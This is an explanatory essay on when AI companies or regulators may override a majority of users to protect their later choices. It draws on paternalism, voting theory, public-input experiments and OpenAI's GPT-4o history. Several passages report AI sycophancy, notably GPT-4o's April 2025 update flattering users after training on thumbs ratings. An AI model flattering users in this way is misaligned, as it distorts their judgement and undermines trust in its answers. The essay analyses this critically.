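# When an AI system or its overseers may act against a majority of users to protect later choices

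## What does it mean to act against a user majority in order to protect later choices?

Companies that run AI systems, and the bodies that supervise them, sometimes act against what most users appear to want. They keep a safeguard that users dislike, refuse a popular request or withdraw a product. The usual defence is that giving in would hurt the users or somebody else. A narrower defence is that giving in would leave the users less able to choose well, or freely, later on. Whether that is ever a good enough reason is partly an old question, since philosophers have long argued about paternalism (interfering with people for their own good) and about how far a majority may bind itself. AI systems add a difficulty, because a system that people consult every day can change what they want, and therefore what the majority wants.

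### An invented case

An invented case is easier to analyse than the real choices of this kind that companies such as OpenAI have faced. Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that remembers its users. Under each answer on a contested question, a panel shows the best opposing view. A reset button lets a user see what the assistant has learned about her and delete it. After two years, the company polls its users about the panel and button, which it treats as one feature. One user in five responds, and 70 per cent of those ask the company to remove the feature. The company also runs an A/B test, which compares how two groups of users react to different versions. The group without the feature gives higher ratings and stays longer. Hardly anyone has pressed the reset button in the past year. Some of the company's engineers still want to keep the feature. They suspect that two years of sycophancy,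 meaning excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system, have made users impatient with any view but their own.

If the company keeps the feature, that is an *override*, meaning an act, refusal, restriction or withdrawal that goes against what the people concerned say or show they want. The company acts here as an *overseer*, a person or body with authority to change, restrict or withdraw an AI system. A board, a regulator or a court could also be an overseer. The company is facing an *apparent majority*, one that shows up in votes, ratings, usage figures or petitions but may not match what most users want. Seventy per cent of one-fifth is 14 per cent of all users, and the silent four-fifths may or may not agree with them.

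Users who vote the same way may also want different things. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, used open-ended data on people's preferences and found that people define even a value nearly everyone shares, such as truthfulness, in conflicting ways, and that they disagree outright about how strict an AI system's guardrails should be. In the invented poll, one user may find the panel preachy, while another may only want shorter answers and not know that the reset button would go too.

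The engineers suspect that the poll records a *distortion*, meaning a change in preferences or judgement that came about in a way the person did not accept and would reject if they understood it. The definition depends on how people's views changed, not on what they end up thinking. A user who reads the panel for a year and decides that it wastes her time has changed her mind without distortion. Another user may have dropped it because the assistant praised all her opinions, which earned it good ratings. Her change is a distortion if she would object on learning how it came about, even if nobody at the company intended it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines deception in much the same way, as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not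 consent to if they understood what was happening. Both definitions depend partly on what someone *would* say in a situation that has not arisen, so somebody has to estimate it.

### What users say, what they do and what they would want on reflection

The poll answers are *stated preferences*, what people say they want. The neglected reset button and the longer sessions are evidence of *revealed preferences*, the wants that observers infer from people's behaviour. A *reflective preference* is what a person would want after informed and unhurried thought, for example after seeing her own profile and comparing answers from before and after a reset. She may also hold a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. For example, she can enjoy flattery but not want software to make her vain.

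Behaviour is sometimes as good a guide to people's preferences as their words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran an experiment on how people can best convey their preferences to an AI agent. As few as two observed choices predicted subjects' choices as well as a written prompt did, largely because subjects had trouble putting their preferences into words. Subjects also misjudged which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one. So the fact that users don't use the reset button deserves some weight. But a signal can predict what people will pick without showing that they approve of it. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human preferences AI should follow, argues that raw preferences often reproduce failures that people say they want to escape. People also rarely use some things they would not want to lose, such as fire exits.

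Reflective preferences seem like the natural tie-breaker. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences after being prompted to think about trade-offs. Stability is useful, but it does not prove that the answer is the person's own. Whoever sets up the reflection also influences the result. In a classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, although the odds were identical. Anthropic's constitution nonetheless treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Whether the user would endorse it is probably the right question, but a developer can only infer the answer.

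### The four parts of integrity

The engineers want to protect the *integrity of future choices*, which means that later decisions are still open, informed, free of distortion and revisable. Kanwal and Tran (2026) take a technical approach to a similar idea in *Constructive Alignment*. They treat a user's preferences as changing during use, and propose five limits on how an AI system may change them. Four of these limits correspond roughly to the four parts of integrity.

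A person's options stay open when the alternatives she may want later still exist and she can reach them. Suppose the company also deletes the tool that lets users take their data to a rival. Nobody loses anything that day, but a user who wants to leave next year will have to start again without her data, and many will stay for that reason alone. Kanwal and Tran's rule is that the less certain a system is about what a person wants, the more it should favour actions that preserve or widen her capacity to shape her own future.

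Information is adequate when a person can find out what bears on her decision. A user choosing a mortgage, for example, may hear only the case for a fixed rate because her assistant has learned that she dislikes risk. For information to be adequate, Kanwal and Tran require that the expected error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not grow from one step to the next. They sensibly restrict the rule to factual error and exclude moral disagreement, but this leaves out much of what the panel does, since many contested questions have no error to measure. On those questions, adequate information has to mean something looser, such as knowing that another view exists and what its holders would say for it.

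Freedom from distortion is harder to pin down. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender system tuned for immediate enjoyment, which serves shorter and faster clips until its users lose patience with anything long. Their remedy is a pair of caps. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at time t, between the preferences they expect a person to have under the system and those they expect under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Then

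Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B,

where δ limits the speed of change and B the total. The caps would catch a system that remakes its users quickly. They measure how much people change, however, while distortion depends on how they change, so a patient flatterer could stay under both limits and an inspiring teacher could break them. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing humanlike AI, looks at the route instead: whether alternatives were genuinely available, whether the user's reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed.

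Decisions are revisable when a person can go back on them and the change takes effect. For example, a user might tell the assistant in spring that she wants to leave nursing. By autumn she has changed her mind, but the assistant still filters her news and drafts her letters around the old plan. She approves every letter before it goes out, so in one sense she decides everything. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how past interaction can lock in an assistant's behaviour, argues that keeping the final choice over what an AI system produces does not by itself establish control over the action. The user also has to be able to revise the earlier direction, which is the purpose of the reset button.

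The only limit without a counterpart here is what Kanwal and Tran call inner coherence, which caps conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Someone torn between a better salary and time with her children is under strain, but her choice can still be open, informed, undistorted and revisable.

Removing the feature would leave users with less information and less ability to revise their choices. They would keep most of their options as long as they can still move to another assistant. The dispute is over whether removing it would also leave a distortion in place.

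### Four reasons for overruling users

The company might keep the feature for the users' *own good*, because people who read opposing views make better decisions about money. This is ordinary paternalism. In the analysis given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because it believes this will serve her welfare, interests or values. (Soft paternalism interferes only where a choice is not sufficiently voluntary, or to find out whether it is, while hard paternalism also interferes with voluntary choices.)

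Or the company might be concerned about *harm to others*. Perhaps the panel slows the spread of false rumours about named people. In that case, the users' consent does not settle the matter, because the rumours harm people who never voted.

The engineers themselves argue that without the feature, users will make later decisions, including any decision to bring it back, with the help of an assistant that shows them only one side and that they cannot correct. The philosophical precedent is the idea that restricting a person's autonomy in the short run can protect it in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is essentially how John Stuart Mill argued against letting people contract themselves into slavery.

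That precedent is harder to apply to a majority because it was about one person and her own future. If the company removes the feature for everyone, the 30 per cent who voted to keep it lose it too, and people who sign up next year never get it. Protecting people's ability to choose later is therefore partly a matter of fairness between users. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. On that view, the majority of users is not the only party with a claim.

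Finally, the company might act to repair a distortion that has already happened, which would be a *remedial override*. If sycophancy made people dislike the panel, for example, keeping it could help undo the effect. An overseer that wants to protect later decisions has to forecast what removing the panel would do, whereas one that wants to repair a distortion has to show that the assistant did change people, and through a process they would reject. Kanwal and Tran allow for repair. They point to medicine and public health, where practitioners treat preferences shaped by addiction or misinformation as proper targets of intervention, and they concede that a no-intervention baseline fails where people's preferences already carry the harm.

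Acting to protect later choices includes protecting the conditions under which people make later decisions and repairing distortion. It includes acting for people's own good only when that good is their later freedom, so overriding a majority to get them better investments would not count. In practice, an overseer will have a mix of reasons and be tempted to cite the most respectable one. A fair check is whether that reason would have been enough by itself.

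### How severe is the override?

Overrides range from issuing a notice to closing the service. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Form | What the company would do | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Remove the feature, after a notice nobody asked for about what will go | Have all they asked for |
| Changed default | Add an off switch, but set the feature to "on" for every account | Switch it off at once |
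| Added friction | Make users read an explanation and wait a day before the switch works | Switch it off at some cost |
| Refusal | Keep the feature on for everyone | Ignore it, complain or leave |
| Withdrawal | Take the assistant offline until it stops flattering people | Go elsewhere |
| Covert action | Remove the panel, then secretly slip opposing arguments into answers | Nothing, as they do not know |

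The model for such a ranking comes from public health. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2007 report *Public health* proposed an "intervention ladder" for judging policies. Meer's *The ethics of nudging towards healthier food choices* lists its eight rungs, which range from doing nothing, through information, defaults and incentives, to eliminating choice. In AI products, the important difference is between friction and refusal, because a user who is refused can no longer reverse the overseer's decision herself. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly distinguishes guidelines that users and developers can override from platform-level rules that they cannot.

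The public health ladder has no rung for covert action, but covert action belongs at the top of the ladder used here, even when it changes little. Users cannot object to an override they do not know about, or leave to escape it. Covert action is probably also a distortion itself, since it influences people's judgement in a way they never accepted. Anthropic's constitution applies the same principle on a smaller scale. It says that a model that declines all or part of a task should be open about not helping, and should not secretly deliver worse work. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document.

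Critics have attacked the ladder. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that it assumes people have most autonomy when nobody intervenes, and proposes a two-sided version in which interventions can increase or reduce autonomy. *Snakes and ladders* goes further, arguing that the model is likely to produce poor decisions. The first objection clearly applies to the invented case, since the reset button gives users control they would otherwise lack. So the ranking is best read as a measure of how much control an override takes from users now, and it cannot determine which form is right. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2022 guidance, *Responding to public health threats*, asks decision-makers to weigh intrusiveness alongside the degree of harm, the certainty of the evidence and the views of those affected. On that approach, a suspicion of sycophancy might support a default but would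 hardly support a withdrawal.

### The dilemma

Suppose the company defers to the majority and removes the feature. If the engineers are right, the assistant will keep flattering its users, who will no longer see the other side or be able to clear the profile that the flattery depends on. The next poll will then be more lopsided. A majority with distorted views will have closed off later choices for itself and others, although nobody voted to do that.

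If the company refuses because the vote is distorted, it claims the power to decide which of its users' wishes are real. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the standard warning against this in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal they would pursue if they were better informed. He attacked the further claim that some truer self in them already wants that goal, so they are not being coerced at all. Anyone who believes this, he wrote, is in a position "to ignore the actual wishes of men or societies". An overseer can ignore users' wishes in the same way by announcing their reflective preference instead of finding out what it is.

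*Situating Vulnerability* argues that a user whose judgement an AI system has gradually taken over may be entirely satisfied, and that surface consent is therefore no evidence of autonomy. That seems correct, but it makes the danger worse in one respect. An overseer who accepts it can dismiss both users' contentment and their protests as symptoms of distortion, and then nothing users say could count against the overseer's judgement. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI designed to support human flourishing, leaves open who has the standing to make such judgements: individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination of them.

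The company in the invented case is badly placed to judge either way, because it built the assistant that may have distorted its users' wishes and it earns more if the feature is removed. Handing the decision to a regulator would remove the conflict of interest, but the regulator would then have the power to decide which votes count.

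## What authority does a majority of users have?

Even if the company's poll was accurate and 70 per cent of all users want the panel and the reset button gone, it isn't obvious that the majority should get its way. In *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?* (2014), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron groups the arguments for majority decision under efficiency, knowledge and fairness. Efficiency helps least here, because counting votes is quick but so is tossing a coin, and neither gives the losers much reason to respect the result.

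### Equal respect for people who disagree

The fairness argument starts from the fact that people who think carefully and in good faith still disagree about justice, yet have to live under the same laws. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argued that majority voting respects them all because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible while weighting everyone's equally. On that basis, Waldron (2006) opposed letting judges strike down legislation that they believe violates individual rights, at least where democratic institutions work reasonably well.

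The philosopher Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, summarised in *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020). He argues that justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what that involves, and their understanding is limited, so they need a form of equality that everyone can see. Christiano thinks only democracy provides it. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, defends a consequence of this view. If someone dislikes a law that her fellow citizens passed by a fair vote, they can tell her that "by disobeying it you fail to respect our equality".

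Not everyone accepts the step from equal respect to majority rule. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, rejects Waldron's version of it, and discusses an objection by Charles Beitz, who thought it took too narrow a view of equal respect. Equal respect also bears on what people decide. If users voted 70 to 30 to drop captions for deaf people, everyone would have had an equal vote, but the result would hardly treat everyone as an equal. (Whether a majority may vote away its own power to choose again is a further dispute.)

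A theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 makes the fairness argument more precise. It covers votes between two options, and assumes four things about the voting rule:

- It always gives a result, even if the result is a tie.
- It is *anonymous*: only the number of votes matters, and not who cast them.
- It is *neutral*: neither option has a head start.
- It is *positively responsive*: if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

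May showed that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Christiano uses anonymity and neutrality to explain what is egalitarian about majority rule, since its outcomes give some people what they want and not others. Giving some people extra votes would break anonymity. Requiring two-thirds support for change would break neutrality, because the status quo could then win with little more than a third of the votes.

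The theorem doesn't establish who should vote, or whether there should be a vote. It also applies only to choices between two options. Suppose users can keep both features, keep only the button, or keep neither. A third rank the options in that order. Another third prefer the button only, then neither, then both. The rest prefer neither, then both, then the button only. Two-thirds of users then prefer both features to the button only, two-thirds prefer the button only to neither, and two-thirds prefer neither to both. If the company holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, whichever option it saves for the second vote will win.

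### The reliability of large groups

The argument from knowledge goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) summarise the theorem as roughly the claim that the probability of the majority picking the correct option approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The theorem assumes that there is a correct option, that each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and that voters' judgements are statistically independent.

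Take a factual question, such as whether users will be worse informed in a year if the company removes the panel. There are 101 voters, so a correct majority needs at least 51 correct votes. If each voter is right with probability 0.55, the probability of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101, which is about 0.84.

Now suppose a flattering assistant has made all these users overconfident about spotting one-sided answers, so each is right with probability 0.45. The majority is then right with probability 0.16. The gap between the two cases grows as the number of users increases.

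| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right with probability 0.55 | Majority is right if each voter is right with probability 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

So if a shared distortion has made people worse than chance, a large number of votes is no reassurance that the majority is right. But an overseer should be careful with this argument, since it works only if the distortion pushes each person's chance of being right below one half. If it lowers that chance from 0.55 to 0.52, a majority of 101 voters is still right about 66 per cent of the time, and a larger group does better.

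Voters' errors can also be correlated. Suppose 40 of the 101 voters copy the same assistant's answer, which is right with probability 0.55, and the other 61 judge independently, each with the same probability of being right. Each voter is as reliable as in the original example, but the majority is now right only about 55 per cent of the time, no better than one person. When the assistant is right, only 11 of the other 61 voters need to be right to make a majority, which is almost certain. When it is wrong, 51 of them need to be right, which almost never happens. In a very large electorate, the majority is likewise no more reliable than one person once more than one voter in eleven copies the assistant. This is a serious problem for votes about AI systems, because the voters may well have consulted the system they are voting on.

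Steingrüber and Baum think real voters almost never meet the assumptions of independence and competence. Some versions of the theorem have weaker assumptions, but anyone who relies on one has to show that its assumptions hold in that case. The theorem also applies to experts. If five independent experts are each right with probability 0.7, their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, as often as the majority of the 101 voters. The company's engineers might not be independent, though, since they share an office, an employer and probably an assistant.

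### Why users differ from citizens

The fairness argument applies when people need a single decision for everyone. A country can't have a different criminal law for each citizen, but a company can often give each user a different setting. An off switch would satisfy the 70 per cent without taking anything from the other 30. Where individual settings are possible, the majority has no claim to decide for the minority, and the company has less reason to refuse the majority. Some choices must still be made for everyone, such as the default setting and how the company trains the underlying model.

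Users can also leave. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its user can easily buy meat herself or switch to another assistant, it coerces her no more than a supermarket that sells only vegan food does. If that assistant has become the standard way to shop, she is no longer free in the same sense. Citizens can emigrate, but that is much harder than changing software. So a majority of users generally has a weaker claim against a company than citizens have against a state, and the claim gets stronger as leaving gets harder.

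A third difference is that users never formed a voting body, and it isn't clear who would belong to one. Someone who opened the app once might count as much as a nurse who uses it on every shift, and a person with five accounts might count five times. Citizens usually know in advance that a vote will bind them, and they can campaign to persuade each other. The respondents to the company's poll may have thought they were filling in a customer survey. Viehoff's argument about disobedience doesn't apply to them or to the four-fifths of users who didn't respond, because neither group had agreed to accept the result.

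The vote also leaves out people who don't use the product but live with its effects, like the victims of false rumours in the invented case. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts everyone affected by an AI system as a stakeholder, which often includes the general public. On that view, even a unanimous vote of users would come from only some of the people entitled to a say.

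Finally, the owner decides what users vote on. Suppose that out of every 100 voters, 30 like both the panel and the button, 30 want neither, and 40 like the button but dislike the panel more. Because the company polls them on the two together, 70 vote to remove both, even though 70 want to keep the button. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a small number of people currently make many of the important decisions in AI development, and choosing how to word a poll is a small example of that power.

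The differences between a majority of users and a majority of citizens are partly differences of degree. Party leaders shape what citizens vote on, and laws affect foreigners who have no vote. But users generally can't vote out a company's board the way citizens can replace their government.

### What users' wishes still count for

The company should not ignore the poll, because people usually know things about their own lives that a developer doesn't. The panel may interrupt someone who is writing a eulogy, or present a fringe theory to a patient as the respectable alternative to her doctor's advice. If 70 per cent of users object, the company should probably look for a fault in the feature before blaming the users. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) defends a similar role for AI tools that summarise public opinion. It argues that decision-makers should treat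 the summaries as guidance and not as binding decisions, because the setting in which people form preferences helps to shape them.

Users' wishes also have a claim to respect. A company that limits what someone can do with a tool she relies on owes her a reason, whether she is one of seventy objectors or the only one. The size of the majority therefore matters much less to this claim than to the weight of users' wishes as evidence. Neither the claim nor the evidence gives users a right to decide, but together they require the company to explain a refusal and address what users actually object to.

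### Could a broader vote justify an AI system's rules?

A fairer process, open to everyone affected, might have the authority that a customer poll lacks. Steingrüber and Baum examine this idea by comparing democratic approaches with "epistocratic" ones, which defer to experts on ethics. They start from uncertainty, since reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, how much they matter, and even whether such questions have true answers. If a developer could prove that a rule was correct, that would justify imposing it. Since nobody can, supporters of democratic approaches hope that giving everyone a say will justify the rule instead.

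One argument for giving a majority authority is that people know what is good for them better than experts do. Steingrüber and Baum reply that supporters of this argument have to account for cases in which voters seem to act against their own interests. The argument that crowds are reliable has the weaknesses already described. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, while the case for democratic approaches rests partly on doubt about whether there is one.

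They find more promise in the argument that a democratic process prevents illegitimate coercion, but they doubt every step. The rules of an AI system can coerce people only if those people have no good alternative. Even then, someone who is uncertain about ethics in general has to explain why she is confident that coercion is wrong. There may also be a non-democratic justification. For example, a developer could weight each moral theory by its plausibility and choose the action with the best weighted score.

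The process needs a justification too. Equal votes and inclusive debate are moral commitments, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. People may also agree on too little to govern an AI system, and if the developer decides the rest, the worry about coercion returns. Experts might avoid coercion without any vote by ensuring that people can always choose between several AI systems with different values.

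Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough by itself, and suggest combining expert judgement with public input and safeguards against monopoly. They leave open the hard question of which decisions should go to whom. Their point about alternatives also means that the more the invented company dominates its market, the harder it is to defend a refusal by saying that users can go elsewhere.

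### How companies have used public input

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, is the best-known experiment. It adapted Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements outside the project's scope, which left 275 statements.

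*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of rule by the majority, but the researchers required more than a majority. Software sorted participants by voting pattern into two groups, with roughly 65 and 35 per cent of participants. The score for each statement was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. A statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 70 per cent in the smaller would have had about 86 per cent support overall, but its score would have been 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, below the effective cut-off of 0.723. This rule protects the smaller group, but it isn't neutral in May's sense, because it favours leaving statements out. The researchers chose the cut-off for a practical reason, to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution.

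About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. However, its answers matched the opinions of each US political group slightly less well, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give political opinions. People who ask for an impartial assistant may therefore get one whose answers match their own opinions less closely.

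The participants could not deliberate and did not decide what should happen when principles conflict. The researchers could not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and they avoided claiming that it expressed the will of the US public.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international approach by OpenAI. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate how well the document matches the participants' views, because the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.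 OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. It chose the prompts and did not check its final proposals with the participants. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules highest in the document's hierarchy.

By 2026, public input of this kind was still advisory in the published examples. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment as one of the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Sepúlveda Coelho, who analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of the AI system they would like, found only one step towards a more participatory Constitutional AI, and it covered only the United States. The same analysis suggests that there may often be no majority to follow. The most popular value, truthfulness, was requested by 49 per cent of people, and most of the others by fewer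 than a quarter. These were short answers to an open question, so people who left a value out didn't necessarily oppose it. Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework for bringing collective decisions into every stage of development, starting with whether to build a system at all, but their contribution is theoretical.

### What averaging does to a minority

A developer that consults many people also has to combine their answers. One proposal was based on the Moral Machine, a study in which millions of people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars. It represents each person's preferences as a list of weights and averages the lists. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) showed that this gives a minority less than its proportional share of disputed decisions, even if everyone reports their preferences honestly.

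Suppose 70 per cent of users care only about how short an answer is, and 30 per cent only about how balanced it is. Their weights for brevity and balance are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average is (0.7, 0.3). When one answer is shorter and another is more balanced, the balanced one wins only if its lead in balance is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the other's lead in brevity. In general, if the minority's share of the population is α and the angle between the two groups' weights is θ, the average lies at an angle φ from the majority's weights, where

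tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

Feffer and colleagues assume that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, so the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputed cases. If the minority is 30 per cent of the people and the angle θ between the groups is 90 degrees, φ is about 23.2 degrees and the minority wins about 26 per cent of the disputes. Its share falls further below 30 per cent as the angle between the groups grows, reaching one dispute in eight at 150 degrees.

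The minority loses even more influence when people answer strategically. In the example, the majority doesn't care about balance, but if its members claim to dislike it and report weights of about (0.90, −0.43), they exactly cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups settle into stable strategies, known as a pure-strategy equilibrium. Such an equilibrium may not exist when the groups are similar in size and almost directly opposed.

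The proof uses a simplified model in which everyone in a group has the same preferences. Real AI training combines feedback in more complicated ways, so the exact shares don't carry over. If users instead voted on each pair of answers separately, the minority in the example would win nothing. Taking the median of each weight would have the same result. Picking one user at random and following her preferences would let the minority win 30 per cent of disputes on average and remove any reason to lie, but critics object that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. Even a company determined to follow its users would therefore have to choose a formula. Depending on the formula, the 30 per cent who want balanced answers could win none of the disputes, about a quarter of them or a proportional share.

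## Do ratings, votes and petitions show what most users want?

A company has to find out what its users want before it can combine their wishes by any formula. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. During that time, it had evidence of users' wishes from A/B tests, counts of returning users, expert testers' impressions and public protests. These sources often disagreed, and OpenAI followed different ones at different times.

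### An update that users liked in tests

Users' preferences helped shape GPT-4o. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, reports that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the users' choices. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI also used data from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

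OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

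OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested them on small groups of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users preferred the answers of a version staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, return rates had become an important measure at the company. A spokeswoman defended the measure by saying that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is probably true of most people, but people also return to things they find hard to stop using.

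OpenAI's A/B tests were badly suited to catching flattery. They measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the company had just trained the update partly on thumbs ratings. If flattery raises ratings, training on ratings will make a model more flattering, and that model will then score better on a test based on ratings.

Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Because the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy, OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good numbers. It relied on the numbers and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April.

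Complaints began at once. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the launch "the wrong call". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and these included the restored version.

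Three things may explain why people in the test liked a model that people on social media mocked. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The two groups may also have known different things. Someone in a small test who reads that her idea is brilliant may not realise that the model tells everyone so, whereas someone who has seen twenty screenshots of the same praise does. Finally, the groups may have been made up of different kinds of people. Neither those who post about chatbots nor those who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a random sample of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 500 million a week. So the complaints don't establish that most users disliked the update, although they did expose a fault that the ratings had hidden.

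After its April update, OpenAI promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. The update is a good reason to allow such decisions, but it is only one case. To know how far to trust testers' impressions, one would also need to know how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

### Withdrawal, protest and retirement

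On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o without a transition period (Willison, 2025). After many users protested, Altman announced that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users had it again. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

The #keep4o protest was intense, but it is hard to tell how widespread it was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from only 381 accounts over nine days in August. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13 per cent described it as part of the user's work or routine. Lai warns that the posts may not represent users who said nothing in public.

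Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a longer period, analysing 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. Wu used a language model to sort the posts by topic and by the reasons they gave. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. This is good evidence of why supporters cared, but it can't show how many users agreed with them, since people who were glad to see the model go had little reason to use the hashtag.

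The dispute continued while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. In October, according to To Vima, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults, at least for now. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

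### The 0.1 per cent and the 20,000 signatures

To support its decision to retire GPT-4o, OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. More than 20,000 people had signed petitions to keep it, though reports differ on whether there was one petition or several. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026) reports over 21,000 signatures on a single petition, while To Vima reports more than 20,000 people across more than half a dozen.

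Even the number of people represented by the 0.1 per cent is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* (2026) used 800 million weekly users and got about 800,000. The lower figure may be closer because OpenAI was describing what users chose each day, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement which total it had used.

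The more serious problem is that by 2026 only people paying at least $20 a month could choose the model, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for each new chat. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objected that OpenAI had calculated its percentage from a total made up mostly of free users, who had no access. The objection is fair. If, for illustration, one user in twenty had a paid account, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could have chosen GPT-4o. Including people who used it once a week would raise that share.

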